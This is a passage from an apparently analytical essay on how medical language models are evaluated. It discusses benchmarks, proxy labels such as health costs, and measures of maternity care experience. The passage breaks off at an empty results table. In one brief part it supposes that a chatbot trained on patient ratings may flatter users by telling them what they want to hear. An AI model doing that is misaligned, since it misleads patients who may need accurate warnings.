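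The next step is to turn these labels into a benchmark, as Goodwin and Demner-Fushman (2022) did in *Clinical Language Understanding Evaluation (CLUE)*. They explain that research groups were already building models to predict deaths and identify diseases from clinical text, but used different data, different splits between training and test cases, and different metrics, so nobody could tell which approach worked best. They derived four tasks from MIMIC, fixed the splits and supplied the software. This made models easier to compare, but it also gave the next research group a reason to choose one of the same four tasks, because there would be no other scores to compare with a score on a new task.

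Publication incentives may also have drawn research toward these outcomes. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts a public leaderboard, which ranks models by score, among the components of a predictive benchmark. A higher rank is an easy result to explain. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes Koch and Peterson, who argue that where only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". *Position* (2026) also criticizes machine learning for judging work by benchmark numbers. The last two papers argue from familiarity with the field. Neither compares what happens to otherwise similar papers with and without a leading score, so the effect of publication incentives is plausible but unmeasured.

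*The Shaky Foundations of Clinical Foundation Models* (2023) surveyed more than 80 models trained on medical text or records. Researchers had tested most of the text models on traditional tasks, such as finding the names of drugs or diseases, using MIMIC or PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The survey describes the tasks in use as "relatively easy to evaluate". *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark for newer language models, uses real clinical text in more than one language, but its tasks still include predicting length of stay, death and diagnosis codes.

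Panch, Pollard and colleagues (2020), in *Yes, but will it work for my patients?*, report that clinicians often complain that data scientists "go where the data is rather than where the needs are". They conclude that whoever designs a benchmark dataset largely decides which clinical problems get solved first. Several of them work in the laboratory that produced the MIMIC dataset, so they have seen this happen.

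### The cost of labelling

Spasic and Nenadic (2020), in *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, reviewed 110 studies from 2015 to 2018. Most used only hundreds or thousands of documents, even where far more were available. One study used 562 out of 2.5 million, and another used 2,159 out of 24 million. Spasic and Nenadic attribute this mainly to the effort of annotation, in which a person reads each document and marks the right answer. Annotation is slow and error-prone, and other researchers can rarely reuse the annotations because they suit only one task.

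The larger datasets, with tens of thousands of documents or more, mostly came from studies that used information already in the record as the label. Examples include death in hospital, readmission, emergency visits and the diagnosis codes that hospitals use for billing. This is fairly direct evidence that recorded outcomes let researchers work on a scale they could not otherwise reach.

Suppose a team wants to label 10,000 maternity notes for signs that staff ignored a woman's concerns. If two clinicians read every note and each reading takes three minutes, the labelling would take 1,000 hours of clinicians' time (the figures are invented, but not excessive). Extracting a depression code for the same 10,000 women might take an afternoon. The clinicians' labels would probably also be worse, because a midwife who didn't listen is unlikely to have written that down.

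### Patient privacy

Researchers can use free labels only if they have access to the records. When Blagec and colleagues compiled their catalogue, 28.2 per cent of the datasets were open to everyone, 9.5 per cent required registration and 13.1 per cent required a written request. Researchers outside the original team had no confirmed way to get the rest. In cancer research, *Natural Language Processing of Clinical Notes for Cancer Research and Patient Care* identifies restricted access to clinical data as the dominant barrier. Privacy law accounts for some of the restrictions, and hospitals often add their own because they fear disclosure and legal liability. Many papers offer their data "on reasonable request", but such requests often go unanswered or lead to long negotiations.

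Panch and colleagues explain that US privacy law allows a hospital to release health information once it has removed 18 kinds of identifier, including names and contact details. Removing identifiers is presumably easier for a table of ages and diagnosis codes than for a woman's own account of her labour, because the details that make her account informative may also identify her.

Privacy also makes it hard to use one of the cheaper ways to label text, paying members of the public to do it online, because a hospital can't readily share its patients' notes with them. Spasic and Nenadic describe an experiment in which paid members of the public did annotation that called for medical knowledge. These workers agreed with one another less than medical experts did, though still reasonably well.

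Getting access to clinical notes and paying to label them are separate obstacles. Researchers inside a hospital may have access to millions of notes but no money to label them, while outsiders would lack access even if labelling were free. Language models may reduce the cost by doing some of the labelling, but researchers would still need permission to read the notes.

Privacy could explain why so much work relies on the same few sources. Social media posts are often public, exam questions involve no patients, and MIMIC is open to qualified researchers. This explanation fits both the preference for social media that Antoniak and colleagues noticed and the 5 per cent in Bedi and colleagues' review, but it is an inference, because neither group established why researchers chose their data.

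### How well documented are these causes?

The cost of annotation and the limits on access are well-documented obstacles. Spasic and Nenadic found a link between large datasets and ready-made labels, which is partial evidence that these obstacles steer researchers towards particular outcomes. That evidence comes from research on health care in general, so applying it to maternity care is an inference. Researchers who predict postpartum depression were not asked in any of these studies why they chose that outcome.

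Researchers may have chosen the illness because it matters, and someone with unlimited money and perfect access might well study it too. Convenience better explains why studies use a diagnosis code as the label when a psychiatric interview would be more accurate, and why few studies follow women until they recover.

Blagec and colleagues' results also suggest that convenience is not the whole explanation. Hospitals keep enormous numbers of appointment and billing records, yet the study found no benchmark for scheduling and none that directly represented billing work. Privacy may explain some of this. Blagec and colleagues suggest that researchers also prioritize tasks directly related to treatment, such as diagnosis, and overlook paperwork, even though it takes up much of clinicians' time. If so, the pattern comes partly from what researchers consider important or interesting, and better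 data alone would not change that.

### Health costs as a proxy for need

The best-known case of a convenient label going wrong shows every step clearly, although it involves neither a language model nor maternity care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients with complex needs for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Because this help was expensive, the program gave each patient a risk score. The health system in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

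The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. It was trained to predict the total cost of a patient's care in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race as an input. Predicting cost seemed reasonable because sicker patients usually need more care, insurers record every payment, and saving money was one of the aims.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The score predicted cost about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 per cent of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.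 Their blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests were also worse, so the gap did not depend only on how doctors had recorded diagnoses.

This is because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in medicine and discrimination by doctors. A program that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate Black patients' needs. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

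They then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the 3 per cent of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Label used in training | Share of all costs found in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions found in the top group | Black patients in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
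| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own label best, but the differences in performance were modest. The choice of label had a much larger effect on who would get help, with almost twice as many Black patients in the top group under the third label as under the first.

A standard comparison would have made this hard to notice. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used programs, including this one, it measured accuracy by how well each predicted cost. A company that retrained its program to predict chronic conditions instead of cost would presumably have dropped in that ranking, even though the program had become better at finding sick patients.

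*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would also have passed a conventional check of construct validity, because it is a reliable measure that predicts well. That seems right if one checks all patients together, but less convincing if one checks each group separately. Obermeyer and colleagues discovered the problem in roughly that way, by comparing the score with other measures of health and finding that the relationship differed by race. The usual tools could have caught the error if someone had applied them to need instead of cost.

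Doctors did not catch much of it either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, and choosing the sickest patients at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

### What fixed labels are good for

The same case also supports the use of fixed labels. Obermeyer and colleagues could measure the bias because diagnoses and laboratory results were recorded in a standard form. The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and also found that Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores, with an excess of 48,772. When the researchers and the company replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 per cent. Researchers could hardly have measured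 the gap so precisely or tested a correction so quickly through interviews, though interviews might have revealed that some patients felt neglected.

The strongest argument for the approach is that it allows replication. Ma and colleagues traced an inflated score for predicting postpartum depression to a probable mistake in the test. They could do this only because they were able to run the same procedure on the same survey with the same label. Spasic and Nenadic call such direct comparisons rare in clinical language processing, and they value MIMIC for allowing them, even though its data come from a single hospital. *Rethinking radiology AI benchmarks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case for public collections of medical images, which let researchers in different countries build on earlier work. It also warns that narrow benchmarks encourage people to chase rankings.

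Testing a model against fixed labels can also show that it doesn't work, at little expense and without recruiting new patients or putting anyone at risk. *A clinically meaningful foundation model evaluation for structured electronic health records* (2025) tested six general models for coded medical records on 14 prediction tasks, using data on more than six million patients. These models were supposed to need few labelled examples and to work across hospitals, but they were less well calibrated when labels were scarce and still didn't transfer easily between institutions. Failure on such tests is often more informative than success. A model that can't rank women by a recorded diagnosis at a second hospital is unlikely to deserve a trial there, but success at this task doesn't establish that a model would help anyone.

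These advantages come from fixing a label in advance, whichever label is chosen. The manufacturer's combined index was as easy for a computer to score as cost had been. A hospital could also ask every woman the same questions about her care and store the answers with her diagnosis, though it would have to pay to collect them and persuade women that they could answer frankly.

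## Why should experience and quality of care count as outcomes?

Women care about how staff treat them during pregnancy and birth, as well as whether they and their babies stay healthy. An evaluation that records only a diagnosis can therefore show an improvement even when the system has made a woman's care worse. Antoniak and colleagues made this argument about language models in 2024. Their study is small and supports it only weakly, but maternity care research unrelated to computers provides much stronger evidence.

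### The study behind the proposal

Antoniak and colleagues gathered opinions from three groups in the United States: 39 people at an online workshop, 30 health care workers, and 30 people who had given birth in the previous five years. A medical non-profit hosted the workshop, which was about language processing and fairness in maternal health, and many attendees worked in community organisations, public health or research. (A diagram in the paper gives 236 workshop participants, so the 39 are probably those who completed the survey.) The other two groups came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Only a third of the health care workers had ever worked in maternity care.

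Everyone tried a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and carried warnings about privacy and the need to consult a professional. The workshop participants then discussed it in small groups for half an hour, answering questions such as what their dream tool would be and which tools nobody should build. The others answered the same questions in writing. In a survey, everyone picked the five most important values for such tools from a list of 12. Health care workers and people who had given birth chose safety, privacy and performance more often than the workshop participants, who were more likely to choose inclusiveness.

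People who had given birth were very positive about the chatbot. One wished it had been available during late-night feeds, partly to "make me feel like I wasn't alone". The workshop participants unanimously wanted tools that assist staff rather than act on their own, and participants generally disliked the idea of decision-making tools. Antoniak and colleagues point out that research has instead moved towards predicting risk.

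They grouped the comments into themes, added what they knew from earlier guidelines and their own work, and arrived at nine principles:

| Theme | Principle | Example of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Be aware of power dynamics in the care team | Consider whose job a tool might replace |
| Context | Know the politics of your measurements | Settle the goals before collecting data |
| Context | Learn from maternal health traditions and communities | Work with people from other disciplines |
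| Measurements | Optimise for outcomes that support the whole person | Run long-term user studies |
| Measurements | Protect all groups of people giving birth | Test chatbots on different languages and accents |
| Measurements | Hold onto the human | Combine models with interviews |
| Values | Include the voices of those seeking care | Survey them throughout the design process |
| Values | Centre the agency of the person giving birth | Tell her when a tool contributes to a decision |
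| Values | Respect and support your data sources | Credit them and protect their privacy |

The principle about the whole person is the one that concerns outcomes. A workshop participant said, "It's not just about the outcome, right? It's about the whole experience". Antoniak and colleagues accept that predicting postpartum depression is important, but say that breastfeeding without stress and a positive experience of birth are important too. Besides long-term user studies, they recommend labelling texts in new ways, considering subjective or qualitative measures, and using interviews and social media to learn which outcomes people care about. They don't explain how to weigh experience against health when the two conflict.

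The study doesn't show how many women would agree with the principle, because no survey question covered which outcomes mattered. The support for it comes from comments in the discussions and from earlier literature. The samples were small, the people who had given birth all spoke English, and few participants were Asian. The workshop participants had chosen to attend an event about equity and had just heard hours of lectures that covered bias in language processing, so their preference for inclusiveness is unsurprising. Opinions of GPT-3.5, which was superseded long ago, are also a poor guide to opinions of current chatbots.

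### The argument for broader outcomes

Antoniak and colleagues offer principles rather than a formal argument, but their reasoning seems to depend on three claims:

- Patients value more than the absence of disease.
- What researchers measure influences what developers build.
- Leaving experience out of evaluations therefore favours some people's interests over others'.

There is strong evidence that patients value more than the absence of disease. The claims about developers and about whose interests suffer are plausible but need more qualification.

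### What women want from childbirth

*What matters to women during childbirth* (Downe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 35 studies from 19 countries, covering more than 1,800 women. It included studies of what healthy women hoped for and believed about birth, rather than how women rated the care they got, because satisfaction depends partly on expectations. Most women wanted a healthy baby and a clinically and psychologically safe birth, with support from a companion and kind, competent staff. If they needed an intervention, they wanted to take part in the decision.

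Downe and colleagues conclude in their review that women value safety and psychosocial wellbeing equally. "Equally" is probably too strong, because interviews can show that women value both, but not how much of one they would give up for the other. They also disclose that they all believed beforehand that a positive experience matters, though they looked for evidence against their emerging conclusions.

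*New Intrapartum Care Guideline from the World Health Organization* (McGowan) reports that WHO used this review in its guideline on care during labour, which has 26 new recommendations and 30 existing ones. The guideline (WHO, 2018) describes experience of care as no less important than clinical care for achieving the outcomes people want. It adds that many health services don't prioritise respectful care, good communication or a companion in labour, even though these may be fairly cheap. Because the guideline draws on the review, it adds authority to the review's findings but isn't independent evidence for them.

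More recent work suggests that priorities depend on how safe birth is. *From survival to positive childbirth experiences* (Arulpragassam, Kalcik and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of births in health facilities in seven Asian countries, including India, Nepal and Indonesia. Women there put their own survival and their baby's ahead of the experience. One woman in India was unhappy about verbal abuse and an episiotomy (a cut to widen the vaginal opening), but described the birth as positive because the staff had "saved" her. Women in these studies still wanted privacy, explanations and someone with them. It may be reasonable for an evaluation to give survival more weight where many women die in childbirth.

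Treating patients well can also improve their health. *The importance of promoting positive childbirth experiences for women* cites a Cochrane systematic review of trials, which found that continuous support during labour can lead to shorter labours, fewer caesareans and fewer negative feelings about the birth. So even someone who cares only about health outcomes has a reason to ask whether a woman had support.

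*Beyond Judgment* (2026), a survey of 107 mothers, found that some turned to language models when they expected criticism from the people around them, or late at night when nobody else was available. Most valued warmth from people more, but some liked being able to ask questions without being judged. A test of the chatbot's medical accuracy would not measure this benefit.

### Is experience too subjective to measure?

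Women's reports of their care can be hard to interpret. In *Mistreatment during facility-based childbirth in Benin City, Nigeria*, Eluobaju, Okonofua and colleagues (2026) surveyed 656 women who had given birth in the previous year. When asked about particular events, such as a slap, an insult, a procedure without consent or being left alone, 89.5 per cent of the women reported at least one, but only 2.6 per cent called their experience mistreatment. A researcher who asked only for an overall judgement would have concluded that mistreatment was rare. However, the 89.5 per cent figure depends on a broad definition, since a single event of any kind was enough, and the questionnaire had not been formally validated with statistical tests.

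Patients' reports of their care can depend greatly on when and where researchers ask. Sando, Ratcliffe and colleagues (2016), in *The prevalence of disrespect and abuse during facility-based childbirth in urban Tanzania*, interviewed 1,914 women at a hospital in Dar es Salaam a few hours after they gave birth, and 15 per cent reported disrespect or abuse. Among 64 women interviewed at home four to six weeks later, 70 per cent did. (The paper's table gives a count of 50, which would be 78 per cent.) Reports of physical abuse rose from 5 to 52 per cent.

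Women may have been reluctant to criticise the staff while still in hospital. The 64 women were also unusual in having an observer at the birth. In an earlier study in rural Tanzania, the figure rose only from 19.5 to 28.2 per cent. But the observers, who were trained nurse-midwives from outside the hospital, also recorded high rates of some of these behaviours, so mistaken memories can't fully explain the later reports.

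These results are a reason to ask women about specific events, in private and away from the ward. They don't justify leaving experience out, or preferring an Edinburgh score on the grounds that it is objective, since that score also comes from a woman's own answers.

### Satisfaction and survival

A more serious worry is that patients may like care that harms them. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) used a national survey of 51,946 American adults, with data on deaths for 36,428 of them. The most satisfied quarter of patients had 8.8 per cent higher health spending the following year than the least satisfied quarter, and a 26 per cent higher risk of death over an average of 3.9 years (95 per cent confidence interval 5 to 53 per cent). These figures allow for differences in age, income, illness and earlier use of health care.

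One possible explanation is that patients ask for tests and drugs they don't need, and doctors please them by agreeing. Another is that very ill people rely on and appreciate their doctors more. However, the difference in mortality grew to 44 per cent when the researchers left out patients with poor self-rated health and three or more chronic diseases. In *Satisfied to Death*, a letter to the same journal, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) suggested methodological reasons why the result might be spurious.

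This problem also applies to patient experience, not just satisfaction. Four of the five questions were about experience by AHRQ's definition, because they asked how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time.

Other studies found the opposite. Center for Health Journalism's *Despite benefits, can patient satisfaction scores lead us astray?* describes research by a Harvard team in which hospitals with better experience scores had lower mortality and fewer readmissions. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* cites a study in which Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, spent $2,698 less per patient on major surgery at hospitals that patients rated highly. Addo, Mykletun and Olsen (2026), in *Towards a Quality Care Climate Perspective*, reviewed 220 hospital studies and found that better experience mostly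 went with better outcomes. This evidence is weaker than it seems because they counted satisfaction as an outcome, so part of the association is between two opinions that patients gave about the same stay. Most of the studies also measured experience and outcomes at a single point in time.

The findings can all be true, because Fenton and colleagues compared individual patients while the Harvard team compared hospitals. A well-run hospital may have both kind staff and few deaths, even if its most satisfied patients are those who get every scan they ask for. None of these studies shows that improving patients' experience causes or prevents deaths.

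Neither health nor experience can therefore stand in for the other. Suppose a woman late in pregnancy tells a chatbot that she has a headache and blurred vision, and its reply reassures her so much that she goes to bed. She might give it an excellent rating, but her symptoms can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition involving high blood pressure. An evaluation needs to find out both whether she felt reassured and whether she got to hospital.

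### Does measurement influence what gets built?

Maternity care suggests how a narrow measure can shape a whole service. Sando and colleagues recount that the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals led governments to promote birth in health facilities to reduce maternal deaths. Tanzania concentrated on access, and more women gave birth in facilities, but progress on maternal deaths lagged. Sando and colleagues blame this partly on neglect of quality. In the hospital they studied, two or three staff per shift ran a labour ward with an average of 60 births a day, all of which would count as successes if the measure were births in facilities.

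Fenton and colleagues cite evidence that doctors whose pay depends more on patient satisfaction are more likely to order services of little benefit, such as advanced scans for new back pain. This supports the claim that measurement changes behaviour, but it also suggests a risk in adding experience scores. A chatbot trained to earn high ratings from patients may tell them what they want to hear.

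Adding a sensible measure to an evaluation can still steer developers towards a proxy. *Trust, Safety, and Accuracy* (2026) tested three chatbots on 17 questions about pregnancy, including myths common in India. It considered whether the answers were readable and culturally sensitive as well as medically reliable, which makes it broader than most tests. But the readability scores came from formulas for English text, and a developer could improve them by shortening words and sentences without helping a woman in India understand the advice.

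These examples concern governments, doctors and a possible response by developers, so they are indirect evidence of how developers actually behave. The claim is still probably true, because a company can hardly improve something deliberately if nobody checks whether it has changed.

### More outcomes and selective reporting

Measuring more things makes it easier to find a flattering result by chance. Suppose a chatbot has no effect, and researchers test ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. With 20 outcomes it is 64 per cent. Real outcomes are usually related, which tends to make the chance smaller. Researchers also have a lot of freedom over how they word questions about experience and when they ask them. In Dar es Salaam, for example, a hospital that wanted to look good could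 have published the 15 per cent figure without visiting anyone at home.

Clinical labels, however, allow much the same freedom. Ma and colleagues' seven definitions of postpartum depression produced quite different scores, and a less careful team could have reported only the highest. The same remedy applies to both kinds of outcome. Researchers choose the main outcomes before they collect data, fix the questions and the timing, and publish every result. A study with one main health outcome and one main measure of experience would have at most about a 10 per cent chance of a false positive on either, and researchers could reduce that chance by setting a stricter threshold for each.

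### Who loses when nobody asks

Liu, Underhill and colleagues (2024), in *Disparities in Mistreatment During Childbirth*, surveyed 4,458 people in six US states and New York City about a year after they gave birth. They weighted the answers to represent all live births in those places in 2020. Overall, 13.4 per cent reported mistreatment. The most common complaint, from 7.6 per cent, was that staff had ignored them, refused a request for help or taken too long to respond. Another 4.1 per cent reported that staff had shouted at them or scolded them. Some groups had much higher rates than others:

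| Group | Reported mistreatment | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| History of substance use disorder | 28.1% | 13.1% (no such history) |
| LGBTQ | 25.1% | 12.9% (not LGBTQ) |
| Unplanned caesarean | 19.3% | 12.9% (vaginal birth) |
| Depression, anxiety or another mood disorder before or during pregnancy | 17.6% | 12.2% (none) |
| Medicaid or other public insurance | 16.2% | 12.0% (commercial, military or other) |

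The rate was 15.9 per cent for Black respondents and 13.3 per cent for White respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. Earlier American surveys found larger racial gaps, but they used volunteers instead of representative samples. In one of them, the *Giving Voice to Mothers* study, more than half the participants had planned to give birth at home or in a birth centre, which is very unusual.

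The figures for mood disorders are relevant to models that predict postpartum depression, which are especially likely to flag women with a history of depression. These women are also more likely to report that staff treated them badly. Those whom a model flags correctly may therefore be at higher risk of poor treatment, which the model's score doesn't measure. However, low mood might affect how women remember the birth, and the comparison doesn't adjust for other differences.

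A workshop participant in the study by Antoniak and colleagues worried that insurers would use language models to cut corners and keep the profit. A health care worker wrote that "an AI chatbot can eliminate the need for a Doula", someone who gives a woman practical and emotional support through birth. Hospitals and insurers would see the savings from such a change in their accounts, but the loss of support might not be recorded anywhere unless somebody asked the women.

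The argument for measuring experience applies to systems that change what happens to patients, and to a research field that hardly ever asks patients about their experience. Not every study has to measure it. For example, leaving it out of a test of how well a model extracts drug names from notes harms nobody.

### The risk of surveillance

More measurement also means more records about pregnant women, a danger Antoniak and colleagues acknowledge. In some places, information about a pregnancy could help incriminate the woman. Companies could also use it to set insurance rates or target advertising. Even harmless data collection can use up money better spent on well-known problems. Antoniak and colleagues advise researchers to collect only what they need and store it securely.

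That advice is in some tension with their suggestion to use social media to learn which outcomes people care about, because they also criticise research for monitoring mothers. Reading public posts to decide what to ask in a survey is presumably less intrusive than predicting whether a particular mother is depressed, but the women who wrote the posts may not have agreed to either.

A survey about care has an advantage over a prediction of depression because it mainly examines the staff. A hospital learns about its own care when a woman reports that nobody answered her call for help, whereas a model's prediction that she will become depressed gives the hospital a sensitive record about her, possibly without her knowledge. Her survey answers could still cause trouble for her if the staff can identify her and she returns to the same ward for her next baby. Anonymous surveys reduce that risk,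 but they prevent researchers from linking her answers to her medical record and checking whether the women whom a model flagged received better or worse care than the rest.

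## How can experience and quality of care be measured?

The most direct way is to ask women, using questions that researchers have already tested. Maternity care has several good questionnaires, including one with only seven questions. Researchers can also analyse what women write about their care, or what clinicians write about them. These texts can reveal problems that no questionnaire covers, but they are a weaker basis for measurement because the people who write are seldom typical and somebody has to check the computer's results against a human reading.

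### Health, experience and satisfaction

Patient-reported outcome measures (PROMs) are questionnaires in which patients describe their own health, while patient-reported experience measures (PREMs) cover what happened during their care. *Quality of Cancer Care in Switzerland* gives whether treatment reduced a patient's pain as an example of outcome, and whether anyone explained the treatment properly as an example of experience. Satisfaction is separate from both and also depends on what the patient expected.

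A single survey can cover outcomes, experience and satisfaction. *Standardized outcome measures for pregnancy and childbirth, an ICHOM proposal* (Nijagal, Wissig and colleagues, 2018) includes questions about how confident a woman feels about breastfeeding (outcome), whether she had information in time to help her decide about her care (experience), and how satisfied she is with the results of her care (satisfaction).

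To tell whether a questionnaire measures experience or satisfaction, one has to read its questions, because the title is not a reliable guide. *Patient-centeredness*, a German-language article, warns that researchers don't always keep the two apart.

### Agreeing on a core outcome set

A core outcome set is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that everyone working on a condition measures. Without one, results are hard to compare. Some hospitals define heavy bleeding after birth by the volume of blood lost, for example, and others by whether the woman needed a transfusion.

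The International Consortium for Health Outcomes Measurement (ICHOM), a non-profit organisation, produces lists of this kind for comparing health services. For pregnancy and childbirth it brought together 19 experts and two representatives of patients. Between May 2015 and May 2016 they held nine teleconferences and voted by a modified Delphi method, in which members vote separately, discuss the results and vote again:

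1. A project team drew up a list of possible outcomes from the literature, existing registries and a discussion with five pregnant or recently pregnant women.
2. Members scored the importance of each outcome from 1 to 9.
3. An outcome went into the set if at least 70 per cent of those voting gave it 7 or more, and dropped out if at least 70 per cent gave it 3 or less.
4. The team revised the remaining outcomes for another vote, and settled any that were still undecided by a yes-or-no vote.

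Between 73 and 82 per cent of members answered each survey, so an outcome could meet the 70 per cent rule with the support of about half the group.

The final set has 24 measures. Twelve come from hospital records, including deaths, transfusions and premature births. Women report the other twelve. One of these is postpartum depression, the subject of much prediction research, and others include incontinence, pain during sex, attachment to the baby and trust in the staff.

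The experts did not at first vote to include the experience of birth in ICHOM's list of outcomes. ICHOM then showed the draft list to women in an online survey, and 84 per cent agreed that it captured the outcomes that mattered most. But when the survey asked what was missing, comments pointed to the quality of the birth experience, and the group unanimously added it. This is good evidence for consulting patients before a list is final, although only 105 women answered and the survey link had spread through the experts' own social networks.

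The set also specifies facts to collect about each woman, such as her age, earlier births and medical history. Without these, a hospital that takes the most complicated pregnancies would look worse than one that sends them elsewhere. Data collection stops six months after the birth because fewer women answer questionnaires as time passes, though Nijagal and colleagues accept that some problems appear later. They also acknowledge that low-income countries had little representation and that some of the measures still needed validation.

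### How researchers build a maternity questionnaire

A core outcome set specifies what to measure, but someone still has to write questions that women understand. Afulani, Diamond-Smith and colleagues (2017) did this for care during birth in *Development of a tool to measure person-centered maternity care in developing settings*. They collected questions from earlier work, asked experts to review them, and tested them on new mothers, who explained how they had arrived at each answer.

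In the draft, women were to agree or disagree with statements. Some of the experts had advised against this format because people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, and it worked badly in the interviews. Women in India often just replied "sometimes". The researchers therefore changed the answers to frequencies, from "no, never" to "yes, all the time". After surveying women in Kenya, they dropped questions that overlapped or had little connection with the rest.

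The Person-Centered Maternity Care scale has 30 questions, including whether staff treated the woman with respect, whether they asked permission before examining her, and whether she could have someone with her during labour. Each answer scores 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 90. The average in Kenya was about 60.

Afulani, Akanlu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of the person-centered postnatal care scale*, adapted the method to care after birth. They began with about 80 questions, had 102 by the time of a first survey in Ghana, and finished with 38, plus a short form of 20. The questions include "Did you feel health workers listened to you?" and one about whether staff asked about the woman's emotional health. The researchers convert the total to a score from 0 to 100.

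*The Mother's Autonomy in Decision Making (MADM) scale* (Vedam, Stoll and colleagues, 2017) presents a much narrower questionnaire, which measures whether a patient could lead the decisions about her maternity care. Women in British Columbia helped to design it because existing questionnaires did not measure this. Its seven statements include "I was given enough time to thoroughly consider the different maternity care options" and "My ____ respected that choice", where the blank stands for the midwife or doctor. Each answer scores 1 to 6, for a total of 7 to 42.

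The *Childbirth experience questionnaire (CEQ)* (Dencker, Taft and colleagues, 2010) is more about how the woman felt. Its 22 items fall into four groups: her own capacity ("I felt strong"), professional support ("My midwife understood my needs"), perceived safety, and participation. Each item is scored from 1 to 4, and each group's score is the average of its items.

| Questionnaire | Women in the main test | Items | Score range | Cronbach's alpha |
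|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-Centered Maternity Care | 1,387 in Kenya | 30 | 0–90 | 0.86 |
| Person-Centered Postnatal Care | 1,376 in Ghana and Kenya | 38 | 0–100 | 0.93 |
| Mother's Autonomy in Decision Making | 1,672 in Canada | 7 | 7–42 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Childbirth Experience | 920 in Sweden | 22 | 1–4 for each group | 0.62–0.88 |

### What the validation figures mean

Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently the answers to a set of questions go together. Researchers usually want at least 0.7. If *k* is the number of questions and *r* is the average correlation between pairs of them, then for standardised answers:

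alpha = *k* × *r* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

Alpha therefore rises with the number of questions. The postnatal scale's 38 questions have an average correlation of only 0.25 but an alpha of 0.93. Seven questions with the same correlation would have an alpha of 0.70. The seven autonomy statements have an alpha of 0.96, which requires an average correlation of about 0.77, so a woman who agrees with one of them tends to agree with them all. The score is reliable, but a shorter version might be nearly as reliable.

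A high alpha doesn't establish construct validity. One way to check it is to test whether scores differ between groups as expected. On the Kenyan scale, women satisfied with their care scored about 11 points higher than dissatisfied women, and very satisfied women scored about 17 points higher. In Sweden, women who had an emergency caesarean or an instrumental birth scored lower than other women on all four parts of the questionnaire. The gap was 0.72 standard deviations for own capacity and 0.34 for professional support. This pattern is reassuring because a difficult birth should affect a woman's sense of her own strength more than her opinion of the midwife.

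Vedam and colleagues found a median autonomy score of 40 among women who saw midwives, 29 with family doctors and 28 with obstetricians. Longer appointments explain part of the difference. But in appointments under 15 minutes, midwives' patients still had a median of 30, compared with 22 or 23 for doctors' patients. Women were not assigned to midwives at random, so some of the remaining gap may reflect differences between women who choose midwives and those who choose doctors.

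Statistical tests can also lead researchers to remove questions that matter. Dencker and colleagues dropped two items on the partner's support because 80 to 90 per cent of women gave the best possible answer. Such a question does not help rank women by their experience, but it may be very important to the other 10 to 20 per cent.

The postnatal scale has a more serious gap, which is that it leaves out mistreatment. Its developers removed the questions about neglect, shouting, rough handling, discrimination and bribes because few women reported these things and the answers were only weakly related to those for the other questions. A woman whom a nurse had slapped could therefore still score 100. The earlier scale for birth kept its questions on verbal and physical abuse despite their weak statistical results. Users of the postnatal scale should probably ask about abuse separately and report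 the answers as a count.

In Kenya, as in Dar es Salaam, women interviewed soon after the birth were more positive. Those interviewed in the first week scored 67 on average, compared with 59 for those interviewed later. Dencker and colleagues waited a month so that the women's initial relief would have passed and they would have little contact with the staff they were judging.

### Sorting comments and stories

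Free comments can reveal topics missing from a questionnaire, as they did for ICHOM. To turn comments into a measurement, researchers first write a codebook, which lists categories such as "staff ignored a request for help" and gives rules for applying them. At least two people then sort the same comments independently to see whether they agree. If a computer will sort the rest, researchers compare its labels with human labels on comments held back for testing.

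A study of mothers' posts on Reddit, a discussion website, shows why this comparison is necessary. In *He gets to be the fun parent*, Sabri, Malik and colleagues (2026) investigated what burnt-out mothers ask for online. They collected 28,346 posts that mentioned burnout, and first had to find those written by mothers. Three people labelled 1,800 posts, counting a writer as a mother only if she said she was one. They had agreed on all 30 posts in a trial round, so each then worked alone. That agreement is encouraging, but 30 posts are limited evidence that they labelled the other 1,770 consistently.

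The researchers then tested GPT-4o and DeBERTa on 360 of the labelled posts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, got written instructions and, in some tests, a few examples. DeBERTa, a much smaller model, was fine-tuned on the human labels. The researchers measured agreement by F1, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, averaged over the two categories.

| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
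|---|---|---|
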